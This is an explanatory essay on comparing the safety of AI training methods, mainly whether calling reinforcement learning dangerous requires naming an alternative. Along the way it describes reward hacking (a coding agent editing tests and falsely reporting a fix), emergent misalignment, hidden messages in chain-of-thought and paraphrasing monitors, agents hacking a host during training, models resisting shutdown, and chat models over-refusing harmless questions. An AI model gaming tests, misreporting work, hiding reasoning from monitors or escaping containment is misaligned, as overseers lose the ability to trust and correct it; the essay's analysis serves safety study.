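# Comparing the safety of AI training methods: when a claim needs a named alternative

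## The question and the terms it needs

A training method for an AI system is a procedure that changes how a model behaves. Developers have several, and people who discuss AI safety often rank them. Reinforcement learning (RL) in particular has a reputation for danger. In RL, a model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the better-scored ones more likely. People often call RL dangerous without naming the method that would replace it, and there is disagreement about whether anyone can judge such a claim.

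Chris Leong (2024) posted *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* on 5 May on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion concerns AI risk. His question holds capability (roughly, what tasks the model can do) fixed. If a developer is going to build a model of a particular capability, would it be safer to get there with less RL? One reader's reply began, "Compared to what?"

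To see what that reply asks for, it helps to know what the methods are and what they do to a model.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments of reference pages and web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which is built on the same base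 model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Post-training separates the two. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example answers written by people or another model, and train the model to reproduce those answers. The update rule is the same as in pretraining, and only the text is different.

RL needs a way to grade answers, but it doesn't need example answers. The developer supplies prompts, the model generates answers, the grader gives each answer a number (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that answers with a high reward become more probable. In mathematics or programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct, and RL that uses such checks is called RL with verifiable rewards. Software cannot check tone or helpfulness in this way, so RL from human feedback (RLHF)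 uses a learned grader. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict these preferences, and its score serves as the reward.

Developers rarely use only one of these. By Lambert's account, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe others copied, with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then trained a reward model on 33,000 prompts and ran RL on 31,000. DeepSeek trained R1 with a round of SFT, a large round of RL, SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and then more RL. So a model described as "trained with RL" has nearly always been shaped by SFT too. The name of the algorithm also doesn't specify most of the procedure. A complete description of a training method has to include its data or reward, its algorithm and the model it starts from.

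### Three answers to one prompt

In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks for a prime number between 10 and 16. The right answers are 11 and 13. Before training, the model answers 11 half the time, 13 a tenth of the time, and 15, which is wrong, the rest of the time.

Now a developer runs SFT with 13 as the example answer. Each step raises the probability of 13. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, each step also lowers the others, including the probability of 11, although 11 is correct. If training continues long enough, the model almost always answers 13.

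With RL, the developer writes a grader that gives a score of 1 for a prime and 0 for anything else. The model answers the prompt many times, and out of every ten answers, about five are 11, one is 13 and four are 15. The algorithm then makes 11 and 13 more likely and 15 less likely. In the ideal case, 15 disappears and 11 and 13 keep their ratio of five to one.

| Answer | Starting model | After SFT on "13" | After RL that rewards primes |
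|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| 13 | 10% | 100% | 17% |
| 15 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

These numbers are invented, and real runs are noisier, but the RL column follows from a result in the literature. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, and under some regularity conditions, policy gradient methods (a standard family of RL algorithms) end at the full-reward solution closest to where the model started, out of those available to them. SFT moves the model toward the example answers, however far they are from where it started.

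The results in the table depend on the example answers and the starting model, so they don't support a general conclusion about either method. If the example answers had contained 11 and 13 in a ratio of five to one, SFT would have reached the same result as RL. If the starting model had never answered 13, SFT could still have taught it to, but RL would not have, because the grader can only reward answers the model produces.

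### Whose outputs, and how far from the start

RL researchers call a model a policy when they think of it as a rule for choosing outputs. Training is on-policy when it uses the model's own outputs, and off-policy when the outputs come from another source, such as human writers or a different model. In the prime-number example, the RL run is on-policy and the SFT run is off-policy. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) classify RL and SFT the same way in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

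The sorting is only a rule of thumb. A developer can sample answers from a model, keep the correct ones and run SFT on those, and Shenfeld and colleagues count an equivalent procedure in their experiments as on-policy. People also differ on how strictly to define "on-policy". Lambert explains that in the RL literature, on-policy data come from exactly the current version of the model, whereas people who tune models on preferences also accept outputs from the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that started that stage of training.

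The starting model is the model that a training method is applied to. It need not be a base model in the sense above, though the literature uses the terms loosely. Shenfeld and colleagues measure how far training moves a model from its "base", but their language experiments begin with Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. The difference can matter a good deal for safety, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can lose that behaviour. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, further SFT can degrade or overwrite safety-relevant behaviour learned in earlier stages.

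The usual measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If P stands for the probabilities of the trained model and Q for those of the starting model, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. When the two models give identical probabilities, the result is zero.

If the starting model gives two outcomes 50% each and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.193. Swapping P and Q gives 0.223. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often call it one, and a reported figure means little without knowing which model came first in the formula. In the prime-number example, with the trained model first, the divergence from the starting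 model is about 0.51 for RL and about 2.30 for SFT.

Developers use KL divergence to limit how far training changes a model, as well as to measure the change. In RLHF, they commonly subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the model's divergence from a reference model, a frozen copy most often taken after SFT. This penalty keeps the model from learning to produce strange text that happens to score well.

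KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its start, not whether it has become more harmful. Suppose the two outcomes above are a safe answer and a harmful one. A model that goes from giving harmful answers 50% of the time to 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.193 from its start, the same as a model that makes that change with safe answers.

### Two kinds of failure

Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits aimed at the reward or measurement itself, and treats it as closely related to specification gaming, the broader behavior of satisfying an objective as written without achieving its purpose. If the grader in the prime-number example had checked only that the answer was odd, 15 would have received full marks and RL would have left it at 40%.

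Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow flawed task. Betley and colleagues named the effect after they ran SFT on GPT-4o with deliberately insecure code and the resulting model gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts. Wang and colleagues have since produced it with RL too.

### Risk, and what it is a risk of

"More dangerous" compares two quantities, and there is more than one way to do that. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing some stated harm in its first year of use if the developer trains it by method A, and a 1% chance with method B. (These figures are invented too.) Each figure is an absolute risk, the total probability of the harm, whatever the alternatives. The risk difference is the first minus the second, here 2 percentage points. The risk ratio is the first divided by the second, here 3.

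The ratio would still be 3 if the harm were a thousand times rarer under both methods, so a ratio alone does not show how much there is to worry about. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives a real example. On one test of reward hacking with tools, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek had trained with RL, had a rate of 13.9%. The ratio is about 23, and the difference is 13.3 percentage points. The survey recommends reporting any such multiplier with the absolute rates, the task design, and the fact that both models come from one family.

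Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a situation with the system or method and a stated baseline. If the developer would otherwise have used method B, the baseline is 1%, and the marginal risk of choosing A is 2 percentage points, the same as the risk difference. If the developer would otherwise have released nothing, the baseline is the chance that the harm comes about from some other cause, and the 3% and 1% figures don't measure that chance.

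The word "method" is also ambiguous. When people speak of a method's risk, they may mean the risk from the training run, from the resulting model, or from how someone later uses that model.

Harm can happen during training. *The Missing Half* (2026) investigates harmful behaviour during training that affects files, systems and networks, and attributes it to implicit incentives such as self-interest and conflicting goals. The choice of method matters here because the model acts during RL, in some setups with real tools, whereas during ordinary SFT it only processes existing answers and generates nothing.

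The risk of the resulting model lies in what it tends to do when prompted. Wang and colleagues, for example, test their models on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers. Researchers can run such a test without deploying the model.

Deployment then adds users, tools, filters and the operator's own instructions. In 2023 several chat models refused to answer harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer, and "too much RLHF" became a common complaint about new releases. Lambert thinks blaming the training method is inaccurate. The refusals also reflected deployment settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation). The developers' guidelines for their training data also helped set the balance between caution and usefulness.

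So "RL is riskier than SFT" could be true of two training runs but false of the two resulting products. This would happen if the operator of the SFT model gave it access to customers' bank accounts and the operator of the RL model did not.

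## The view that a safety comparison needs a named alternative

Seth Herd, who writes about alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote the reply that began "Compared to what?" His reply was about agents, systems that take a series of actions toward a goal. Many people want agents because they get things done, but developers have to give them goals somehow, and RL is one way to do that. Herd thinks asking whether RL is less safe is meaningless until someone names another way to give an agent goals.

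Leong answered that the question still made sense in the abstract. Herd then asked whether Leong was implicitly comparing RL with whatever developers would use instead, and doubted that people who discuss the subject agree on what that would be. Herd wrote that he had often heard that RL was more dangerous and would have been inclined to say so himself. But much pessimistic writing about AI analyzes how RL is likely to go wrong, and this had started him thinking about what else a developer could do.

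### The alternative Herd names

Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, had described a family of alternatives that January. In his view, developers who use RL try to build a goal into the system by rewarding outcomes they like, but those rewards may not specify the goal they intended. He proposes that developers first let the system learn about the world by any method that works, then stop the training and select one of the concepts it has learned as its goal.

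He gives three ways to make that choice. Steven Byrnes proposed finding the concept inside an RL agent and resetting the agent's critic (the part that estimates how good a situation is) so that it gives that concept a high value. John Wentworth proposed looking inside a trained network for a part that searches for ways to reach goals, and pointing it at the concept the developer wants. The simplest, which Herd put forward in his reply to Leong, is for agents built on language models, which do most of their "thinking" in words. The developer states the goal to the agent in ordinary words.

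Herd explains the appeal with an analogy. Suppose you want to teach an alien what "kindness" means and you have no common language. RL is like showing it only examples, perhaps many of them, of people helping each other. The alien might conclude that you meant something close to kindness but importantly different, such as charity. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and signal "that!" If it knew some of your language, you could use the word, plus many others to make the meaning clear.

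Herd also argues that learning by prediction gives a model more information than RL does. Each prediction is compared with what actually came next, in full detail and without anyone having to label the data, while RL gives the model a single number for how good the outcome was. He therefore expects prediction to produce richer concepts, and goals chosen from richer concepts to generalise better to new situations. He also thinks that choosing the goal directly removes the worry about mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for.

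He acknowledges that several problems remain. Developers could choose the wrong concept. The model's idea of human flourishing could differ from ours in ways that show up only in unfamiliar circumstances, and a concept's meaning can shift if any part of the network keeps learning. Partly for these reasons, he prefers a modest first goal, roughly "do what I mean, and check with me", so that people can still correct the system.

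This argument rests on how the methods work, and Herd reports no experiment that compares them. It is also unclear how separate the methods are. One reader of *Goals selected from learned knowledge* objected that RLHF might do the same thing, because on one hypothesis it mainly selects among things the model learned in pretraining. Herd agreed, and wondered whether "explicit goal selection" would have been a better name. He also warns that the problems of RL return if a developer gives an agent its goals in words but also trains it with RL. This applies to a model trained by a recipe like DeepSeek's for R1 whenever a user gives it an instruction.

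These are serious objections, but readers could only raise them because Herd had said what his alternative was.

### What goes wrong when nobody names it

The argument doesn't depend on Herd's alternative being a good one. "Safer" is a relation between two things, like "taller". Someone who says only "RL is less safe" has named one of them, and must have the other in mind for the sentence to be true or false. Listeners have to guess what it is, and they don't all guess the same thing.

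Suppose that RL carries a 4% risk of some stated harm, alternative A carries 2% and alternative B carries 10%. (The figures are invented.)

| Comparator | Its risk | Risk of RL minus its risk | Verdict on RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative A | 2% | +2 percentage points | Less safe |
| Alternative B | 10% | −6 percentage points | Safer |

RL is the same in both rows. Two people who accept all three figures can still argue about whether RL is "less safe" if one compares it with A and the other with B. It is harder to notice when people seem to agree but don't. If one person puts the risk of RL at 4% and compares it with A, and another puts it at 40% and compares it with B, they will agree that RL is less safe and never find out that their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

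In practice, people tend to fill the gap with one of four things.

The first is no training at all. The developer leaves the base model as it is, or doesn't build the system. A model that only continues documents will do little harm as an agent because it does little of anything as an agent, so almost any method that produces a working agent looks less safe beside it. (Whether a fair comparison has to hold usefulness fixed is a separate dispute.)

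Other people have current practice in mind, which changes over time and already includes RL, as the training recipes for InstructGPT and R1 show. Calling RL less safe than current practice therefore comes close to comparing RL with itself, unless the speaker means that developers should use less RL than they do now.

A third candidate is the best feasible method, meaning the safest one that developers could really use. By definition, no feasible method is safer, so RL can at most be equally safe. Saying that RL is less safe than this method just means that a safer feasible method exists, and the obvious next step is to name it.

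The last is an ideal method that nobody can build, one that gives a system exactly the goals its developers intend. Every real method is less safe than that, including RL, SFT and Herd's proposal, so this comparison gives no reason to choose one of them over another.

This happened between well-informed people in a dispute after the release of ChatGPT, though the dispute was about RLHF's commercial impact rather than its safety. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team, had written that it wasn't very important to the business. This baffled a commenter, who thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano was comparing RLHF with SFT. He thought SFT on good dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that the step from OpenAI's supervised model to its RLHF model had been modest. The two also disagreed about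 facts, including how much else had improved since GPT-3. But RLHF could easily have made a large difference compared with GPT-3 and a small one compared with SFT.

### What epidemiologists mean by a well-defined question

Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about the causes of death. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) objected that the many observational studies finding a strong effect of obesity on mortality never specify which interventions on body mass index they are comparing.

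The objection rests on how epidemiologists define an effect. In the potential outcomes approach, each person has one outcome that would follow from treatment 1 and another that would follow from treatment 0, and the average effect on mortality is

Effect = Pr(death if everyone received treatment 1) − Pr(death if everyone received treatment 0)

Both terms need a definite meaning. To connect them to real data, researchers assume consistency. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the assumption that the treatment has no hidden versions and that the outcome that arises naturally is the same as the one an intervention would produce.

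BMI has many hidden versions. One person can reach a BMI of 20 by exercise and another by liposuction, and there is no reason to expect them to live equally long. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk of death over ten years is 10% for people who stay obese, 6% for those who reach 20 by exercise and 10% for those who reach it by liposuction. If nine out of ten of the thinner people in a study exercised and the rest had liposuction, their average risk is 6.4% and obesity appears to add 3.6 percentage points. If half had liposuction, the average is 8% and obesity appears to add only 2 points. Both calculations are correct, but the results differ because "a BMI of 20" covers more than one thing that could happen to a person.

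The question in the title of Hernán (2016), *Does water kill?*, is obviously too vague, because water kills people who drown in it and saves people who are dying of thirst. Asking whether a swig of fresh water kills is a little better, and asking about a swig from the Broad Street pump, the source of a cholera outbreak in London in 1854, is better still. Hernán recommends adding detail until no meaningful vagueness is left, with both sides of the comparison defined reasonably unambiguously. Drinking from the pump might be compared with drinking from a different pump or with drinking nothing for a week, and it could be the safer option in the second comparison.

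"Less RL", like "a lower BMI", can be achieved in several ways. A developer could stop the RL stage early, or replace it with SFT on answers that people wrote. The developer could also use SFT on answers from a model that someone else trained with RL, which removes RL from the developer's own procedure but has the new model copy behaviour that RL produced. Or the developer could pretrain a larger model and rely on prompts. The claim that less RL would be safer may be true of one of these methods and false of the others.

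Not all epidemiologists accept Hernán's requirement. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Jan Vandenbroucke and his co-authors complain that it stops researchers from counting states as causes. It would exclude obesity, high blood pressure and the BRCA1 gene variants that raise the risk of breast cancer, though much of epidemiology's success has come from studying such causes. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a rival framework for causal inference, borrowed Hernán and Taubman's title for his reply, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* He argues that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can intervene on them, and that manipulation is only a convenient way to learn about them. Hernán describes the matter as a current debate.

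These objections are weaker when applied to training methods. A developer chooses a training method, carries it out step by step, and could write it down in full, whereas nobody chooses to carry a BRCA1 variant. Pearl disputes whether researchers must say how a cause would come to take a different value, but in his framework, too, the size of an effect is the difference between the outcomes at two values of the cause.

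### Causation with a "rather than" in it

Some philosophers think causation itself involves a comparison. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2005 that causation relates four things, whereas the usual view includes only a cause and an effect. As Weber and De Bal report his view, a full causal claim has the form "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* is the set of alternatives to the cause and E* the set of alternatives to the effect. Neither set may be empty, so a causal claim that leaves out the alternatives is incomplete.

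With the invented risks from earlier, using RL rather than A raises the probability of harm, and using RL rather than B lowers it. On Schaffer's account, these are two different causal claims, both true, and there is no further fact about what RL by itself does to the risk.

A causal claim can also have a "rather than" on the effect, which is easier to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes accounts that put a contrast only on the effect, others that put one only on the cause, and Schaffer's, which puts one on both. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug and edits the test so that the broken program passes. RL might explain why it edited the test rather than reporting failure, but not why it couldn't fix the bug. A complaint that "RL caused this" could be about the edit or about the failure to fix the bug.

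According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely assume the two-place view but seldom defend it. Schaffer's theory is one of several rivals to that view, so it can't settle the dispute about RL by itself. *Contrastive Causation* (2015), a set of slides, argues that the theory needs an account of which contrasts are admissible, that the context of a causal claim decides this, and that stating the contrast is redundant once the context is clear.

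That seems right about ordinary speech, and it makes the demand for a named alternative more reasonable. If two engineers are choosing between an RL run and an SFT run they have planned together, one can say "RL is less safe" and the other will know the comparison is with the SFT run. Readers of a public forum share no such plan, so the speaker has to name the alternative when the context doesn't make it clear.

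### A comparison with both sides named

Christiano gave a good example in a comment on whether RLHF is more dangerous than imitation, which trains a model to copy a demonstrator. He thought there was a simple reason for imitation to be safer. A model that imitates won't deliberately do things the demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas RLHF may produce very creative ways of getting reward, some of which may be harmful.

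He names both methods and says what makes one safer than the other, so other people can look for cases where the claim fails. The mechanism depends partly on who the demonstrator is and what the model learns from the demonstrations. In Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, the model gave malicious answers that appeared nowhere in its training data. Imitating a careful expert and imitating someone who writes sabotaged programs are not equally safe, so a comparison that names "imitation" should also specify what kind.

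Christiano didn't think his reason was what people usually had in mind when they called RLHF less safe. He took them to mean that RLHF makes models more likely to be deceptively aligned, which is when a model behaves well in training because that serves some other goal it has, or that it makes models generalise badly in other ways. He said he didn't know of a precise statement of that argument. People sometimes cited an experiment in which RLHF-trained models said they did not want to be shut down, but he didn't consider this reasonable evidence of deceptive alignment.

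He also separated the point about creative actions from the question of whether RLHF was more dangerous overall. He thought that, for equally useful models, RLHF was probably not more dangerous than imitation, or than prompting a purely predictive model to produce the desired text. He was uncertain about this, and suspected that the differences were small and that finding them would take experiments.

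## The view that the question can be asked of one method alone

Leong didn't accept that his question was incomplete. He told Herd it was still valid to ask "in the abstract" whether RL is a particularly dangerous way to train an AI system. After Leong explained that he was looking for the arguments people claim to have against RL itself, Herd agreed that the question was useful, but he still compared RL with learning by prediction when he gave his reasons.

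Leong's reply changes the question slightly. His title asked whether less RL would make AI "safer", but in his reply he asks whether RL is "dangerous", a word people often use of a single thing. A doctor can call a patient's blood pressure dangerous without naming another patient. But Leong's word "particularly" implies a comparison, because a method can be particularly dangerous only if some other methods are less so.

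Without that word, Leong could mean that RL carries more risk than anyone should accept (a threshold claim). He could mean that RL works in a way that produces bad behaviour, whatever other methods do (a claim about mechanism). Or he could mean that RL is worse than every alternative developers could realistically use, so the claim holds whichever one is picked (a claim of dominance).

### "Safe" and "safer"

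The linguist Christopher Kennedy (2007), in *Vagueness and Grammar*, separates adjectives like "tall" from adjectives like "dry". "Tall" has no cutoff of its own. Speakers take one from a comparison class, so someone tall for a jockey can be short for a basketball player. A towel is dry when there is no water in it, whatever other towels are like. One test is whether the word goes with "completely", as "dry" does and "tall" doesn't. By this test "safe" belongs with "dry", and "completely safe" means free of risk. This helps Leong's case, since "safe", like "dry", need not relate two things just because its comparative does.

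No training method is free of risk, so if "dangerous" only means "not completely safe", every method is dangerous, including RL and SFT. *Safety is more than the antonym of risk* (Möller, Hansson and Peterson, 2006) distinguishes this absolute concept of safety from a relative one, on which something is safe once its risk is down to a tolerable level. "Relative" here means relative to a level of risk, so a method can pass or fail a 1% risk limit without anyone measuring a second method.

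They also treat safety as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the harm would be, how probable it is and how well anyone knows that probability. *Safety and decision-making*, a thesis by Niklas Möller, argues that common safety principles in engineering make sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk. So two training runs with the same estimated risk may not be equally safe if one estimate is well supported and the other is little more than a guess.

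### A risk above the limit

Suppose people have agreed to tolerate at most a 1% chance of a specified harm. Whether a training run meets that limit depends on the whole range of risk levels consistent with the evidence.

| Range of risk the evidence allows | Verdict at a limit of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.6% | Safe enough |
| 3% to 9% | Too dangerous |
| 0.1% to 10% | Not settled |

A critic needs evidence that the risk is at least 1% to show that RL is too dangerous in this sense, and a developer needs evidence that it is at most 1% to show that RL is safe enough. In the last row, neither has the evidence they need, so the decision depends on who has to prove their case.

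Neither needs a rival method, but both need many other details. Hansson (2006) says in *Safe Design* that the first question to settle in any design is "Safe against what?" People hold a bridge's designer responsible if it collapses, but usually not if someone dives off it. According to Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, safety engineers handle this by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world that count as the system, stating the conditions in which it will operate, and usually considering only harm from its intended use. Then they ask whether using it in those conditions poses an unacceptable risk.

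The weak part of Leong's reply is therefore "in the abstract". Nobody can say what the risk of RL in the abstract is, because it has no boundary or operating conditions, but someone could try to estimate the risk of a particular RL run with a known model, reward, set of tools and sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

An absolute limit on risk can also depend on a comparison. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the company's policy on severe harms, sets an absolute test by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk once a model reaches certain levels of capability. But OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, including that it is "net new", and judging whether a risk is new requires a baseline.

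Calling a method "too dangerous" also implies a comparison, in this case with not training at all. That verdict gives a developer a reason to stop training, but not to switch methods. If RL carries a 3% risk and SFT carries 2%, both exceed a limit of 1%. A developer who hears only that RL failed may switch to SFT and still be over the limit.

### What RL rewards

RL makes outputs that score well more likely, and a lie can score well. This follows from the definition of RL, so it is true regardless of what other methods do.

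Suppose a developer trains a coding agent and gives it a reward of 1 whenever the tests pass. In 99% of attempts the agent tries to fix the program, and it succeeds one time in five. In the other 1% it edits the tests and reports a fix, which always earns the reward. Assume that each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average reward, and that the agent gets no better at honest repairs. Cheating then gains on honest work by a factor of five (1 divided by 0.2) in every round, so after k rounds

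odds of cheating = (1/99) × 5^k

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |

Researchers could establish this in a real run by showing that the deceptive attempts earned reward and became more common as training went on. They would have to compare the model with its own earlier versions, but they wouldn't need a second method.

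The mechanism doesn't show that RL is dangerous, though, because how much harm it does depends on the grader and on how often the model cheats to begin with. If the grader catches nine cheats out of ten, for example, cheating earns 0.1 on average against 0.2 for honest work, and the odds of cheating halve in every round.

SFT can also teach a model to cheat. If the developer samples attempts from the same agent, keeps the ones that passed the tests and runs SFT on them, 4.8% of the training examples will be cheats, the same share as in the table after one round. SFT on answers written by people has no such feedback loop, but it teaches the model whatever lies the answers contain. So the claim that RL can reward deception is true without any comparison to other methods, but a developer who treats it as a reason to avoid RL has to know how often other methods teach deception too.

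### The case for staying with language models

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues at length from how RL works. The post appeared on a forum three months after OpenAI reported using RL to train o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It objects to "open-ended RL", which aims to make a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems, but not to RLHF that only makes a model more helpful.

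The argument starts from how each method assigns credit. Ordinary language modelling gives the model credit for each token separately, whereas in open-ended RL the credit for an early token also depends on the rewards for later tokens. Open-ended RL therefore favours planning, meaning early steps that lead to higher rewards later. The author thinks this makes strategic deception more likely.

The author also worries about the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks logical but carries hidden information to later steps. Finally, training a model to imitate human writing does little to push it beyond human ability, while rewards for solving problems can keep improving it past that level.

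Every step of the argument contrasts RL with "pure language modeling", and the post concludes that humanity would be safer staying with the latter for now. The title condemns RL without naming an alternative, but the text names one and specifies that it includes RLHF for helpfulness and systems that call a language model many times or give it tools.

Because the alternative was named, a reader who works in machine learning could argue that it was the more dangerous method. The reader imagined a large language model and a small one that learn to do arithmetic with remainders equally well. The large one learns through SFT to give the answer immediately. The small one can't do that, so the developer uses RL to reward it for working through the problem in writing and getting it right. The reader preferred the small model because it can't solve the problems without the written steps, so the steps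 probably show how it solves them and people can monitor them. Developers could check this by altering the steps and seeing whether the answers get worse, and could occasionally paraphrase the text to destroy any hidden messages. The author doubted that paraphrasing would be enough if the model had a strong incentive to get around it.

The same reader also thought that RL makes any given model riskier, and would have rated Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as riskier than Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is consistent with the reader's other opinion, because a model trained with RL can look riskier than the same model without it and still look safer than a larger model that reaches the same ability in a less readable way. Neither person reported an experiment, so the exchange doesn't show who was right about how readable a model's reasoning is after RL.

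The author replied that it was wrong to take a level of capability as given, because the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level, even if developers have robust safety features. This is a threshold claim and can be assessed without a rival method. But it concerns capability, so it applies equally to a model that reached the dangerous level through pretraining alone.

### Worse than every realistic alternative

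Herd commented on the post too. He agreed with it, but he put the chance that humanity would stop at pure language models at approximately zero, because people want systems that do their work for them. This matters for the claim that RL is worse than every realistic alternative. Someone who makes that claim doesn't have to name an alternative, but is still comparing RL with all of them at once:

risk(RL) > risk(M), for every method M on the list of realistic alternatives

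One way to show that RL is riskier than every realistic alternative is to estimate the risk of each method. Another is to show that RL has a hazard that all the others lack, and that none of them has a hazard of its own that is as bad. A single counterexample refutes the claim. In the invented example where the risk is 4% for RL, 2% for alternative A and 10% for alternative B, B refutes the claim if B is realistic.

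The comparison then depends heavily on which methods are on the list of realistic ones. If "realistic" means that developers know how to do it, pure language modelling qualifies, since they did it for years. If it means that competing companies would actually choose it, by Herd's forecast it does not. A strict enough definition leaves the list empty, which makes it trivially true that RL is worse than every method on the list, and equally true that RL is better than every method on it.

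The claim is also stronger than a developer needs, since one safer method that does the job is reason enough to give up RL.

### Safety cases for a training run

Of the things Leong could mean, the threshold claim most clearly works without a rival method, and OpenAI has since proposed a test of that kind for its own RL. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier RL run (one that trains the most capable models). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives nearly the same definition,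 a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Neither definition mentions an alternative, so whether a developer satisfies either one doesn't depend on whether SFT would have been better or worse. The developer also has the burden of proof, so a run whose risk might be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% doesn't go ahead, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

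Much of OpenAI's guidelines also concerns mechanism. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers following them should avoid rewarding reward hacks and should adjust graders so that models lose reward for exploiting the test environment. Developers should hide the chain of thought from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach a model to disguise its reasoning. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks a run. The guidelines cover only RL and leave out deployment. Singling out RL implies that it needs this scrutiny more than other kinds of training, probably because a model acts during RL, sometimes with real tools.

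By then OpenAI had already made a decision of this kind. After its agents hacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, it held back its largest planned RL run until it had more evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. The alternative to starting the run was to wait. A later lapse in containment led to a wider halt, and Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that RL training of the frontier models started again on 1 October with more safeguards. OpenAI had returned to the same broad method in a different environment. Its objection had been to RL in the old environment, which fits Long's point that safety engineers judge a system under stated conditions.

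Some critics think OpenAI is using the wrong test. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, complained that the company assumes its RL must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a developer should run RL only if it can guarantee that the RL won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. A developer can reduce incidents greatly and still fall short of that guarantee. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. He also doubts that everything on OpenAI's list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

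OpenAI has kept to tests of sufficiency since then. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage, to judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and has access to. OpenAI's leaders then proposed that companies in general should have to show adequate safeguards before their models pass set levels of capability, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want to base those levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. RL of the kind used for o1 is meant to produce those gains, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss much of what RL adds.

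### Limits on a risk nobody can estimate

All this assumes that someone can tell whether a risk is below the limit, which is hard when the harm is rare. If a developer runs n independent tests that represent real use and nothing goes wrong, the chance of failure per test is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a thousand tests, that is 0.3%. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

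Extrapolating from ordinary events doesn't solve the problem. Hansson points out that engineers often lack the data to tell whether a quantity follows a gamma or a lognormal distribution, both bell-like curves with a longer right tail. Suppose the load on a beam averages 1 tonne, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Under both curves, the chance of a load above 1.5 tonnes is about 6%. But the chance of a load above 3 tonnes is about one in 20,000 under the lognormal curve and about one in 400,000 under the gamma curve. Telling the curves apart would require data from the tail, where there is hardly any.

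This is a good argument for comparisons, because people can sometimes rank two risks without being able to measure either. For example, they can tell that a ship is safer with enough lifeboats than without them, even if they don't know how likely it is to sink.

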